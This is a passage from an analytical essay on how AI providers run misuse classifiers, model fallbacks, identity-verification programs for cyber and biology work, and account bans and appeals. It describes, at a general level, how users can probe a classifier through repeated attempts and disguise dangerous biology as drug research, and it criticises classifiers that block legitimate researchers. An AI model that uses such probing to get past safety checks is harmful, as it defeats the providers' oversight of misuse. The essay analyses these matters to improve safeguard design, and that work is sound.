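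Gaming is probably a greater threat to a chatbot than to the systems Cofone and Strandburg had in mind. They expect people to have little chance to falsify the data, because lenders and courts often get it from third parties. They also expect a complex algorithm to be hard to game, because a person would have to understand how its many features combine. But a chatbot user writes the request and can try again within seconds. If the user can see the result of each attempt, then with enough attempts they can get past a classifier without understanding it.

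The secrecy they discuss is also milder than Anthropic's. A bank may hide how it scores loan applications, but the applicant still finds out that the bank said no. Anthropic instead described the restricted work in general terms and hid each decision. Hiding the decisions hinders probing more than hiding the criteria would, but it also keeps people from learning that there was a decision they could object to.

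Cofone and Strandburg add that decision-makers may exaggerate the danger of gaming because secrecy protects them from criticism. Anthropic competes with the developers it was restricting, so it had a commercial reason for the limit as well as a safety one. That commercial reason is grounds to ask for data that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong.

Security engineers have a similar rule. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, provided the key stays secret. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a whole system. By Anthropic's account, the hidden limit did not meet this standard, since the company expected to need a broader classifier once users could see the limit working. But a classifier has no exact equivalent of a key, and each visible decision reveals a little about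 its boundary. Secrecy can reasonably be one layer of protection, but the safeguard shouldn't fail completely when attackers work out where the boundary is.

Secrecy helps most when a signal is easy to change and unrelated to the harm. Suppose a group of attackers uses a script that always leaves two spaces after a comma. A provider can use this signal to find their accounts, but if it reveals the signal, the attackers will fix the script in a minute. The game company Valve delays cheating bans for a similar reason, so that cheaters can't easily tell what gave them away. In both cases the company can hide the signal and still tell people about the ban. Secrecy helps much less when the signal is the restricted work itself, because attackers can't remove it without giving up some of the help they want.

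### What replaced the hidden limit

Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with the fallback it already used for biology and cybersecurity. When the classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model. The fallback model was initially Opus 4.8, but for frontier development it is now Opus 5. Anthropic later added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5. It promises in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that "all fallbacks are transparent".

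Developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API) get a refusal by default instead of a weaker answer. The refusal includes the category "frontier_llm", and the developer can send the request to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger this category.

Giving only the category is the kind of partial disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend. The user learns which rule to dispute but not how the classifier weighs the evidence. The user may still be unable to find the cause, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memories of earlier conversations, and text the user never typed can trigger them.

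Anthropic now tolerates some of the probing it had feared. Its help page says that blocked users can edit a message and retry it on Fable, and that editing an earlier message often helps after a switch. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those the frontier development classifier stops before Fable has written anything. An attacker who tries thousands of wordings therefore pays far more than a user who hits one false positive. The charge is a less harmful deterrent than secrecy, but it makes innocent users pay for the classifier's mistakes and may not deter a wealthy company much.

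Users can now report mistakes, too. In June, Anthropic told them to use the feedback command in its coding tool, click thumbs-down in its apps, or file a "safeguard appeal form" for API requests. Both the announcement and the current help page say that reports help Anthropic tune the classifiers, which may benefit later users, but Anthropic doesn't promise in either place to answer the user or reconsider the request. The announcement also linked to Anthropic's appeals page, which covers banned accounts, organizations on hold and warnings, but doesn't mention appeals against a single flagged request.

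This is probably good enough for an occasional false positive. The user can reword the request or accept the answer from Opus, and most people would have moved on by the time a reviewer replied. It works less well for a university group that studies how to train large models and has its requests flagged every day. Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its help pages on model switching list none for frontier development.

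Anthropic could let such a group ask for one review of all its flagged requests from the past month. The risk that the group would use the review to probe the classifier is a weak reason to refuse, since the group already knows which requests were flagged and the reviewer could decide the case without explaining why. A rival developer might pose as a university group, so the reviewer would have to check who was asking. Wrongly granting an exemption could give a competitor months of help, which is a better reason for caution than the risk of probing.

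## Cyber and biology blocks with identity checks in place of appeals

For cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic already checks who is asking. A virologist or security engineer whose requests keep setting off Fable's classifiers can report the blocks, though Anthropic doesn't promise to review them. They can also apply for access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI runs similar programs. Each company makes one decision about the person instead of reconsidering every blocked request.

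### How Fable blocks a request

Persuading Fable does not lift a block, because classifiers make the decision. Anthropic explains that flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to the weaker Opus model themselves. That model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

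A toxicologist who switches back to Fable and truthfully explains their job may be blocked again, because the classifier reads the whole conversation, including the flagged question. Editing the earlier message helps someone who worded an innocent question badly, but not a toxicologist whose question about a toxin was already clear.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes) and clearly harmful. Anthropic wants the classifier to stop the dual-use and clearly harmful requests. Anthropic also has it block some very likely benign requests as a safety margin.

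The company's reason is that dangerous biology often looks like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can therefore pass off a weapons project as drug development. The safety margin makes this harder because Fable answers only requests that look clearly harmless.

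Anthropic set the widest margin at launch, when it blocked almost all biology queries. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies. In the test, Anthropic's Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. They outperformed specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also concluded that Fable could give an attacker capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else, so a wrongly allowed answer would do great harm.

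Anthropic estimated that refining the safeguards before release would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. Releasing it with the broad block let people in other fields use the model in the meantime, but restricted biologists.

### What the published figures leave out

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This figure covers all users, few of whom are biologists, so biologists could be blocked far more often than the average user. For example, if biologists do professional work in 10,000 of one million sessions, Fable could block something in all 10,000, and in 30,000 other sessions, and 96% of sessions would still have no fallback.

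Anthropic had promoted Fable partly as a tool for drug discovery. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers quickly objected when they learned that Fable would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected the change to mostly benefit people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions.

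Fallbacks can drop by 85% without any reduction for professional researchers. If 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks came from health and coursework questions and 150 from professional research, removing only the first kind would produce the same drop. Anthropic acknowledged that virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger fallbacks, and that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Its current help page, which also covers Fable 5.2, still advises against using Fable models for such work.

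The 85% figure also doesn't measure false negatives. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement doesn't give the share of such requests that the old and new versions missed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more lenient.

Even a published false positive rate might not help biologists much. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the restricted area. Toxicology is inside that area, so blocking a legitimate toxicologist counts as correct, and the classifier could block every toxicologist who used it and still have a false positive rate of zero. In September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among its categories with the lowest false positive rates, and this definition may be part of the reason. Cybersecurity is not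 on that list, so its rate is presumably higher. Biologists would learn more from the share of working researchers' requests that Fable blocks and how often Opus 5 gives them an adequate answer instead.

Under this definition, an appeal against a single block would often fail. A reviewer who applied the rule faithfully would find that the toxicologist had asked about toxicology and uphold the block. The toxicologist needs an exemption from the rule, and whether they qualify for one depends on who they are.

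### What the verification programs offer

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people willing to prove they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak. The Stack reported the launch of its two current tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorized attacks that test a system's security.

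Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also have programs for biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for organizations doing life sciences research, and OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions with service agreements with the company.

| Program and tier | Who can apply | What approval opens |
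|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber, Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals on a paid plan | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 with fewer cyber blocks |
| Anthropic cyber, Red Team Access | Organizations | The same models with a higher level of access |
| Anthropic cyber, Specialized Access | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | The same models; members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier program for defenders, move to this tier |
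| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organizations, and adults on a paid plan | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus the specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic life sciences | Organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
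| OpenAI life sciences | Selected institutions | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

Applicants to Anthropic's cyber program identify themselves and their organization, describe their security work, and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. It puts each successful applicant in the highest tier that the evidence supports.

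OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key and stricter login settings before it checks their identity. It also considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Approved users must still follow both companies' usage policies, and some safeguards stay on for them. But verification gives Daybreak members a way to dispute individual blocks. A member who thinks OpenAI has blocked a clearly defensive request can send its support staff a short description of the task and the request's ID, which staff can use to look up the record.

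### Losing access and contesting a rejection

Anthropic says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" a grant. It publishes general reasons for turning organizations down, such as that their main business isn't defense or that Anthropic can't confirm who they are. Applicants who are asked for more information can fill a gap before the decision, but the program's terms describe no appeal afterward.

OpenAI says more explicitly that if an account remains ineligible after verification, its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks. Some applicants can retry verification. A member who loses access because of weaker login settings can fix the settings, verify their identity again and reapply, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

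OpenAI took the same approach after a mistake of its own. It found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologized, but asked those users to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. When a different fault suspended ChatGPT accounts in June, OpenAI restored them without requiring an appeal. A new check is reasonable if the verification fault let in people whom OpenAI never properly verified, but it is harder to justify for someone who met the old requirements and would fail only the newer ones.

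Temporary suspensions are easier to challenge. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer may lose access to the company's cyber models for seven days if traffic passes a threshold for suspicious activity. The developer can ask support to restore access sooner. If an app gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise the whole organization may lose access.

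OpenAI allows an appeal against a one-week suspension but not against a rejection that may last indefinitely. This may be because staff can examine a suspended customer's past use, whereas a rejected applicant may have only documents. But a rejected applicant could supply better documents, and a second reviewer could check them. Since far fewer people apply than are blocked by a classifier, these reviews would take much less work than reviewing every block.

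OpenAI has a good reason to keep some details secret, because a forger who learned which check had failed could correct the forgery. OpenAI could still tell an applicant that it was unable to confirm their employer. Anthropic's public list of reasons is about this specific and gives a forger little help.

### Why identity is better evidence than a story

In the earlier threshold rule, an identity check adds a feature to x, the set of features the system uses to estimate the risk of misuse. The check's value depends on how much more often honest people pass it than attackers do.

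Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask about a dangerous virus intends harm. If 99% of honest users and 90% of attackers can tell a plausible story in a chat, attackers still make up about one in 11,000 of the people who do. If 90% of honest applicants but only 5% of attackers can pass a check of their identity, employer and work, attackers make up about one in 180,000 of the people approved. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a provider might answer a verified virologist's question and block the same question from anyone else.

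An identity check also makes repeated attempts harder, because an applicant who fails needs another convincing identity, or at least better documents, rather than just a new chat. The reviewer's decision doesn't reveal which words trigger the classifier, so it gives attackers much less help in probing the classifier than a detailed answer to an appeal would. One review can also cover thousands of later requests.

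Verification is weaker against an attacker with a real job in a laboratory. If 60% of attackers in the example could pass, they would make up about one in 15,000 approved users, not much better than with the chat. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that the company had blocked multiple accounts. "Could support" does not show that the scientists wanted a weapon, but the case suggests that scientific credentials alone are not enough.

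Anthropic's cyber program tries to deal with this by looking beyond credentials. The company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use and whether anyone could compel an organization to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so an applicant's employer can count against them even when the employment is genuine.

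Approving the wrong person is also worse than answering one bad request, because approval may open months of use. Approval can cover stronger models too, since Anthropic's tiers include new models as they come out, and an applicant who was an acceptable risk with one model may not be with the next. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

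Providers can limit the damage from misuse by monitoring approved users and withdrawing access. This works best against misuse that takes many steps, such as a long attack on a company's network, because the provider may notice it before the attacker finishes. It works less well if a single answer supplies the missing information for a dangerous experiment.

### Who the checks shut out

Independent researchers can join the cyber programs, but only at the lowest tier. At OpenAI, that tier does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. OpenAI says it is working to offer Blue members reduced refusals on the earlier Astra model. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its strongest models, so an independent researcher may lose less there.

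The biology programs are harder to enter because both accept only organizations. A self-employed toxicologist, or a doctoral student whose university hasn't joined, may be unable to get access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" but says it puts safety first in dual-use cases.

Students have a similar problem in cybersecurity. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18. Anthropic invites independent researchers, software maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who earn rewards by finding security flaws) to apply as individuals, but a student hoping to enter the field may not yet have any work to describe.

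Location can also rule people out. OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, although it may expand the program. Anthropic considers the legal and regulatory environment in which an organization operates. Researchers excluded because of their country can't overcome this with better proof of identity, and an appeal would help only if the reviewer could make an exception to the country rule.

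Both companies point out that people without approval can still do a lot of security work. Anthropic's general models can review code, fix known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in a user's own source code. That is probably enough for most programmers. The general models are less suitable for someone who analyzes malware or has to show that a flaw is exploitable, because the classifiers may interrupt that work. Anthropic says it wants to give defenders advanced tools "as widely as we responsibly can" and is working with the US government to admit more organizations, including some abroad.

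### Privacy and stolen access

Applicants give up privacy both when they prove who they are and when they use the models. Anthropic's cyber program normally requires data retention and allows human review when an automated system flags something. A security firm may have good reason to object, since its conversations can contain details of clients' unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to an attacker who stole the stored conversations.

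Anthropic is developing a system that will let eligible organizations store this data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until it is ready, organizations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the program without retention. Smaller applicants are less likely to have an exemption. People who never apply also give up some privacy, because Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for all Mythos-class models, including Fable, when it launched Fable 5. It promised to log all staff access to the data, delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not train new models on it.

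Stolen credentials are a more direct danger, since a thief can use a verified account without passing any check. Anthropic is giving members of its Defense tier until December 15, 2026 to adopt login methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in. Until then, those keys expire every seven days. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical key whose login credential can't be copied to another device. It also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance.

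These precautions can lock out honest users too. OpenAI's stricter settings disable passwords and the usual recovery by email. Someone who loses a security key can use another registered login method or a saved recovery key, which involves a 48-hour wait. If they lose all of these, they may permanently lose the account, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the settings. This restriction protects against a thief who tells support the same story as the owner would. But an owner who is permanently locked out loses both Daybreak and their ordinary ChatGPT account, including everything in it.

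## Account bans at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

People lose accounts to bans far more often than to mislaid security keys. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let banned users appeal, but a user may get only one attempt, sometimes without being told what they are accused of. The companies reversed some well-known mistaken bans from 2026 without waiting for a successful appeal.

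### What the rules allow

Anthropic lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violating its terms of service. OpenAI's *Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?* adds ignored warnings, signs that someone has hijacked the account, and failure to complete an identity or age check. Google may suspend access to its generative AI services when someone violates its policies, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Google can also suspend access to its coding app Antigravity if a user routes their login through another company's coding tool.

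Many of these rules have little to do with dangerous use. Sharing an account with a colleague is much less dangerous than planning a cyberattack, so a company can be more lenient with appeals about account sharing.

OpenAI added an appeal mechanism to its terms in November 2023, according to Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (2023). It now emails banned users an appeal link. People who can't open the email can use a separate form, and people who never received it can ask for help through chat. Anthropic's appeal form opens only after the user logs in with the banned account. This makes it harder for a stranger to appeal in someone else's name, but could also shut out an owner who has lost control of the login.

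OpenAI asks for the user's ID, any relevant context, the dates of a suspected hijacking, and details of card charges the user doesn't recognize. A hijacking victim can supply all of this, and it may be the information the automated system lacked. A user accused of "Cyber Abuse" with no further detail has nothing as specific to offer.

Both companies also let users contest a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a notice rather than an immediate suspension. Contesting a warning carries little risk for either side, because the user keeps access in the meantime and the company can still ban them later. But OpenAI promises warnings only for certain violations, so some users first learn of a problem when they lose their account.

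The companies differ on second appeals. OpenAI says in its usage policies, as ConductAtlas records them, that users can appeal a mistake and that "we will work to make things right." But its support staff treated the rejection of Madbaron's appeal as final, and other users quote rejection emails that rule out further requests. Anthropic's help page has no rule on second appeals. Google allows up to two appeals for some account violations, according to No AI Lockout, a site that compares providers' rules on suspensions.

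Banned Claude users can usually export their data themselves. OpenAI's staff directed one banned user to the company's Privacy Portal, where people can request a copy of their data, but only after the user had asked about it three times. A download button on the screen that announces the ban would have spared that user the wait.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures every six months. The table combines its reports from February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

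| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why reversals rose faster. It may have banned people less carefully, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. One bad detection rule could also have caught many genuine users, who then appealed and won.

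The periods may not be fully comparable either. In its reports on 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also mentioned its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. If it started counting more kinds of bans, part of the increase comes from the wider definition.

Only three to five of every 100 bans led to an appeal, so the overturn rates don't measure the share of all bans that were mistakes. If all 42,000 of Anthropic's reversals in early 2026 were correct, it wrongly banned at least that many accounts, or 0.37% of those it banned. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. It would be higher if reviewers often upheld wrongful bans.

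There is no good reason to assume that banned users who appeal are like those who don't. A spammer with a thousand accounts may abandon them all, which would make the people who appeal more likely to be innocent than the average banned user. But an innocent person who used Claude twice may switch to another chatbot, while a paying customer who broke the rules loses nothing by appealing, which would have the opposite effect.

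Fake accounts could distort the figures further. If 9 million of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to people who register accounts in bulk and never appeal, only 2.4 million bans would have affected ordinary users. About one in six of those users would have appealed, and 1.75% of their bans would have been reversed, compared with 0.37% of all bans. A company that catches more fake accounts can therefore report a lower share of reversed bans without treating ordinary users any better.

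Anthropic also doesn't break the figures down by reason. A 10% overturn rate for suspected weapons work would call for a different response than the same rate for suspected foreign logins. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes possible bans for suspected foreign logins. In October 2026, users claimed Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports for an identity check. One said he was living in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic's policy lists supported countries but doesn't mention citizenship, and the company had not commented on the complaints.

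If the location rule caused these bans, a user could have shown a visa or proof of address to establish that they lived in a supported country. But in a letter one of the users published, Anthropic said only that it had found "a large number of signals" of Usage Policy violations and that its team had reviewed them. A user who received that letter would not know to send proof of address. Another user said that his appeal had failed, although he could still export his chats.

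*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with separate indicators for whether a company discloses how it enforces its usage policy and how often it does so. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36 points. The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed many of the indicators.

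There were only two indicators in the index on which OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic didn't, and neither concerned enforcement. By this measure, OpenAI was therefore no more open than Anthropic about its bans. The index scores disclosure rather than accuracy, so a company could earn both enforcement points even if it banned the wrong people.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

OpenAI reversed bans in bulk after a mass suspension on June 5, 2026. At 13:26 UTC it began investigating trouble with logins and with its coding tool Codex, according to the log in Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). At 15:19 it announced that a fault had incorrectly suspended some accounts and that it was restoring them. It declared the services recovered at 16:09, but at 21:19 it reported finding more affected users. It restored those accounts too, emailed their owners,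 and closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after the start.

OpenAI did not publish the number of suspended accounts, the cause, or how it noticed the problem. Presumably it could identify most of the accounts from its own records once it understood the fault, which would explain why the users didn't have to prove anything. Reviewing appeals one at a time would have taken much longer. If each review took ten minutes, 10,000 appeals would take about 1,700 hours of staff time.

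A bulk reversal helps only users whose bans the company links to the fault. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a student posting as Kanon0917 reported losing an account at 17:53 UTC that day, almost two hours after OpenAI first declared the services recovered. An outsider can't tell whether the fault was still active or OpenAI banned the student for an unrelated reason. Staff took up the case through a support ticket after the student posted on OpenAI's forum.

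rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, also reported a ban on June 5 and claimed to have received an automated rejection. A member of OpenAI's staff suggested appealing again. When rvarella replied that the system didn't allow it, the staff member said that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and that the outcome stood. OpenAI may well have been right, but rvarella said they didn't understand the accusation and so could not answer it.

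Bans around June 25 drew many more complaints. OpenAI acknowledged a different mistake on its status page that day, in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). At about the same time, it reported that its anti-abuse and anti-fraud systems were "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts", which limited how much some people could use Codex. Neither notice mentioned wrongful bans.

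On the company's forum, however, a staff member wrote in the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* that OpenAI was investigating the reported bans. One user there later regained access and quoted an email in which OpenAI apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The user did not say whether the reversal came from an appeal or from OpenAI's own investigation. The restored account no longer had its paid subscription.

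Two people in the same thread said they had already passed OpenAI's checks for cybersecurity work. If so, verification reduced refusals but did not protect them from a ban. It could have helped them appeal, since OpenAI already knew who they were and what work they did.

### Appeals rejected within minutes

Several users claim that OpenAI rejected their appeals too quickly for anyone to have read them. One person in the forum thread, banned for alleged "Cyber Abuse", claimed that a bot had rejected the appeal within 10 minutes. Haruhi968 (2026), in *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, claimed to have received a standard rejection on June 30, five days after the ban, and another within seconds of appealing again on July 5. *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* claimed that every appeal had received only an automated reply.

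Outsiders can't check these claims, and people who broke the rules can post complaints too. Haruhi968's quick second rejection is weak evidence, because a company that treats its first answer as final would probably reject repeat appeals automatically. Standard wording doesn't prove much either, since a reviewer may send the same letter after a careful investigation.

The claimed ten-minute rejection is more troubling if it was the user's first appeal. A person can read a short record in ten minutes, but the e-commerce study suggested that a quick review is likely to miss mistakes. OpenAI could address much of the suspicion by stating in each decision whether a person reviewed the appeal.

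A recruiter's complaint illustrates what a careful reviewer could add. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe claimed to have pasted job candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for security jobs. According to tanwe, the résumés contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients. tanwe offered job postings and company records as proof, but quoted a rejection in which OpenAI said it would "no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case". After the post, OpenAI's staff continued the discussion through a support ticket.

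If tanwe's report is true, a search for technical faults might find nothing to fix. The company didn't know the user's job, which the user could prove but the company might never discover by itself.

On November 7, 2026, users reported another round of closures of paid, team and free developer accounts, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified.

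### Google's mistake and narrower bans

Google banned the developer Noah on November 28, 2026, and later admitted that the ban was a mistake. Sharma reported that, before Google admitted this, many other developers had concluded that they could lose their whole Google account by using Gemini.

A second complaint, from the developer Ed Andersen, added to the alarm. He wrote that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and led YouTube to suspend his channel from the program that pays creators. He argued that Google should block the service with the problem instead of entire accounts. Elon Musk and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, took up the complaint, and a Google DeepMind employee contacted Andersen directly.

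Google replied that it already works this way when people misuse its AI tools. Its standard approach is to warn the user and then disable only the service involved, such as Gemini or Antigravity, and not the rest of the Google account. There may be exceptions, but a narrow ban limits the damage from a false positive because someone wrongly banned from Gemini can still read their email and use another company's model. That makes the final rejection of an appeal easier to defend than it would be if the ban covered the whole Google account.

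The promise would not have helped Noah, because Google had suspended his account on suspicion of hijacking rather than misuse of AI. A thief who has taken over an account can read its email and reset the owner's other passwords, so Google has good reason to lock everything at once. This kind of ban is also fairly safe to let users contest, because usually only the owner has the phone linked to the account. Google said it was expanding verification by text message so that more people could recover suspended accounts without waiting for a reviewer.

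Sharma's point that most users have only the appeal form applies to OpenAI too. rvarella complained of not having "thousands of followers to make noise as other people have done". Publicity can expose a mistake, but it favors people with an audience, who don't necessarily have the strongest cases. Tracing a fault, as OpenAI did in June, is fairer in this respect because it can restore the accounts of people who never complained.

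### Auditing bans instead of hearing appeals

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that individual appeals are a weak way to govern decisions made in such numbers. She was writing about social media posts, but much of her argument applies to account bans. She calls the result of giving users ever more procedural rights "accountability theatre". A platform can show that it hears appeals without changing the rules, software and staffing that produced the mistakes.

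Douek estimated in an interview on *The Sunday Show* that Facebook had removed about 300,000 posts while they were talking (Hendrix, 2022). Nobody can get every decision right at that rate, so the important choice is which kind of mistake to prefer. Early in the pandemic, Facebook wrongly removed posts by volunteer mask makers because it was trying to enforce a ban on mask advertisements. A looser rule would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeits. Appeals don't settle which of these mistakes is worse.

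Douek also objects that the people who appeal are an arbitrary group. Facebook's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. She sees no reason to think Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. The imbalance is probably greater for chatbots, because Facebook users can see a harmful post and report it, whereas the victim of a scam written with ChatGPT may never know that the scammer had an account.

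Some bans also depend on evidence from outside the banned account. Platforms may act against a group of accounts for working together, even if each account's posts look harmless. A reviewer who sees only one of those accounts could lift a correct ban, or uphold it without being able to explain why.

Douek would put more effort into checking the system in advance and auditing its results. Among other changes, she proposes separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations, so that business interests don't influence individual decisions. *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022) suggests that reviewing random samples of removals might produce fairer outcomes than using the same resources for appeals. Keller points out that spammers and trolls file enormous numbers of groundless appeals and that men appeal more than women.

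Reviewing a random sample of bans can estimate how many are mistaken, which Anthropic's overturn rate can't do because it covers only bans that users appealed. If a company reviewed 2,000 of its 11.4 million bans at random and found 100 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of about one percentage point, assuming the reviewers judged correctly. This would take about 1/200 as many reviews as deciding 398,000 appeals, and it would include people who would never have appealed. The company could also sample accounts it did not ban to find violators it missed.

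But the company in this example would have banned about 570,000 accounts by mistake, and the audit would identify only 100 of them. The other users would stay banned unless the audit revealed a common cause that the company could trace through its records. Scattered mistakes, such as the one tanwe describes, may have no common cause. The auditor might also misjudge tanwe's case, because the logs would contain phrases about hacking but no proof of the user's job.

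In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek, Klonick (2023) agrees that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. She objects to treating them as an alternative to systemic reform, since individual decisions are part of the system and can reveal its faults. She also doubts that audits would avoid becoming theater, citing research on factories to argue that closer observation can lead people to hide what they do and put on a better performance.

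Appeals are also worth hearing for reasons unrelated to the error rate. Verfassungsblog (2024) quotes a list by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price of the roles a person can play in an automated system, which include correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person affected. A banned user who receives a proper explanation gains something even if the ban stands. Neither an audit the user never hears about nor an automatic rejection ten minutes after an appeal provides this.

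Audits are better for measuring how often a company makes mistakes, while appeals are better for returning an account to a particular person. A company could combine them by asking users in the audit's random sample for their side before the auditor decides. Many owners of fake accounts would not reply, but a recruiter could explain the résumés. When the audit or an appeal exposed a bad rule, the company could search for everyone else it had banned under that rule, which would also help people who never appealed.

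### When banned users open new accounts

A final ban protects other people only as long as the banned person stays away. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans, but not how many of them belong to people it has banned before. Someone who opens ten accounts in turn and loses them all adds ten to the total, so returning users could explain part of the rise to 11.4 million.

People can keep several accounts, but the available evidence doesn't show how many return after a ban. Haruhi968 complained on OpenAI's forum from a secondary account. Noah said his suspended Google account was a secondary one. Some developers advised others to create a throwaway account before trying Gemini.

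The share of banned violators who would return on new accounts can decide whether appeals are worth allowing. In the earlier example with 10,000 appeals, allowing them broke even if a wrongful reinstatement did about 4.4 times as much harm as correcting a mistaken ban prevented. Suppose a violator with access does ten times as much harm, so that appeals do more harm than good. If 60% of violators would have opened new accounts and done the same damage anyway, reinstatement adds only four times as much harm on average, and appeals become worth allowing.

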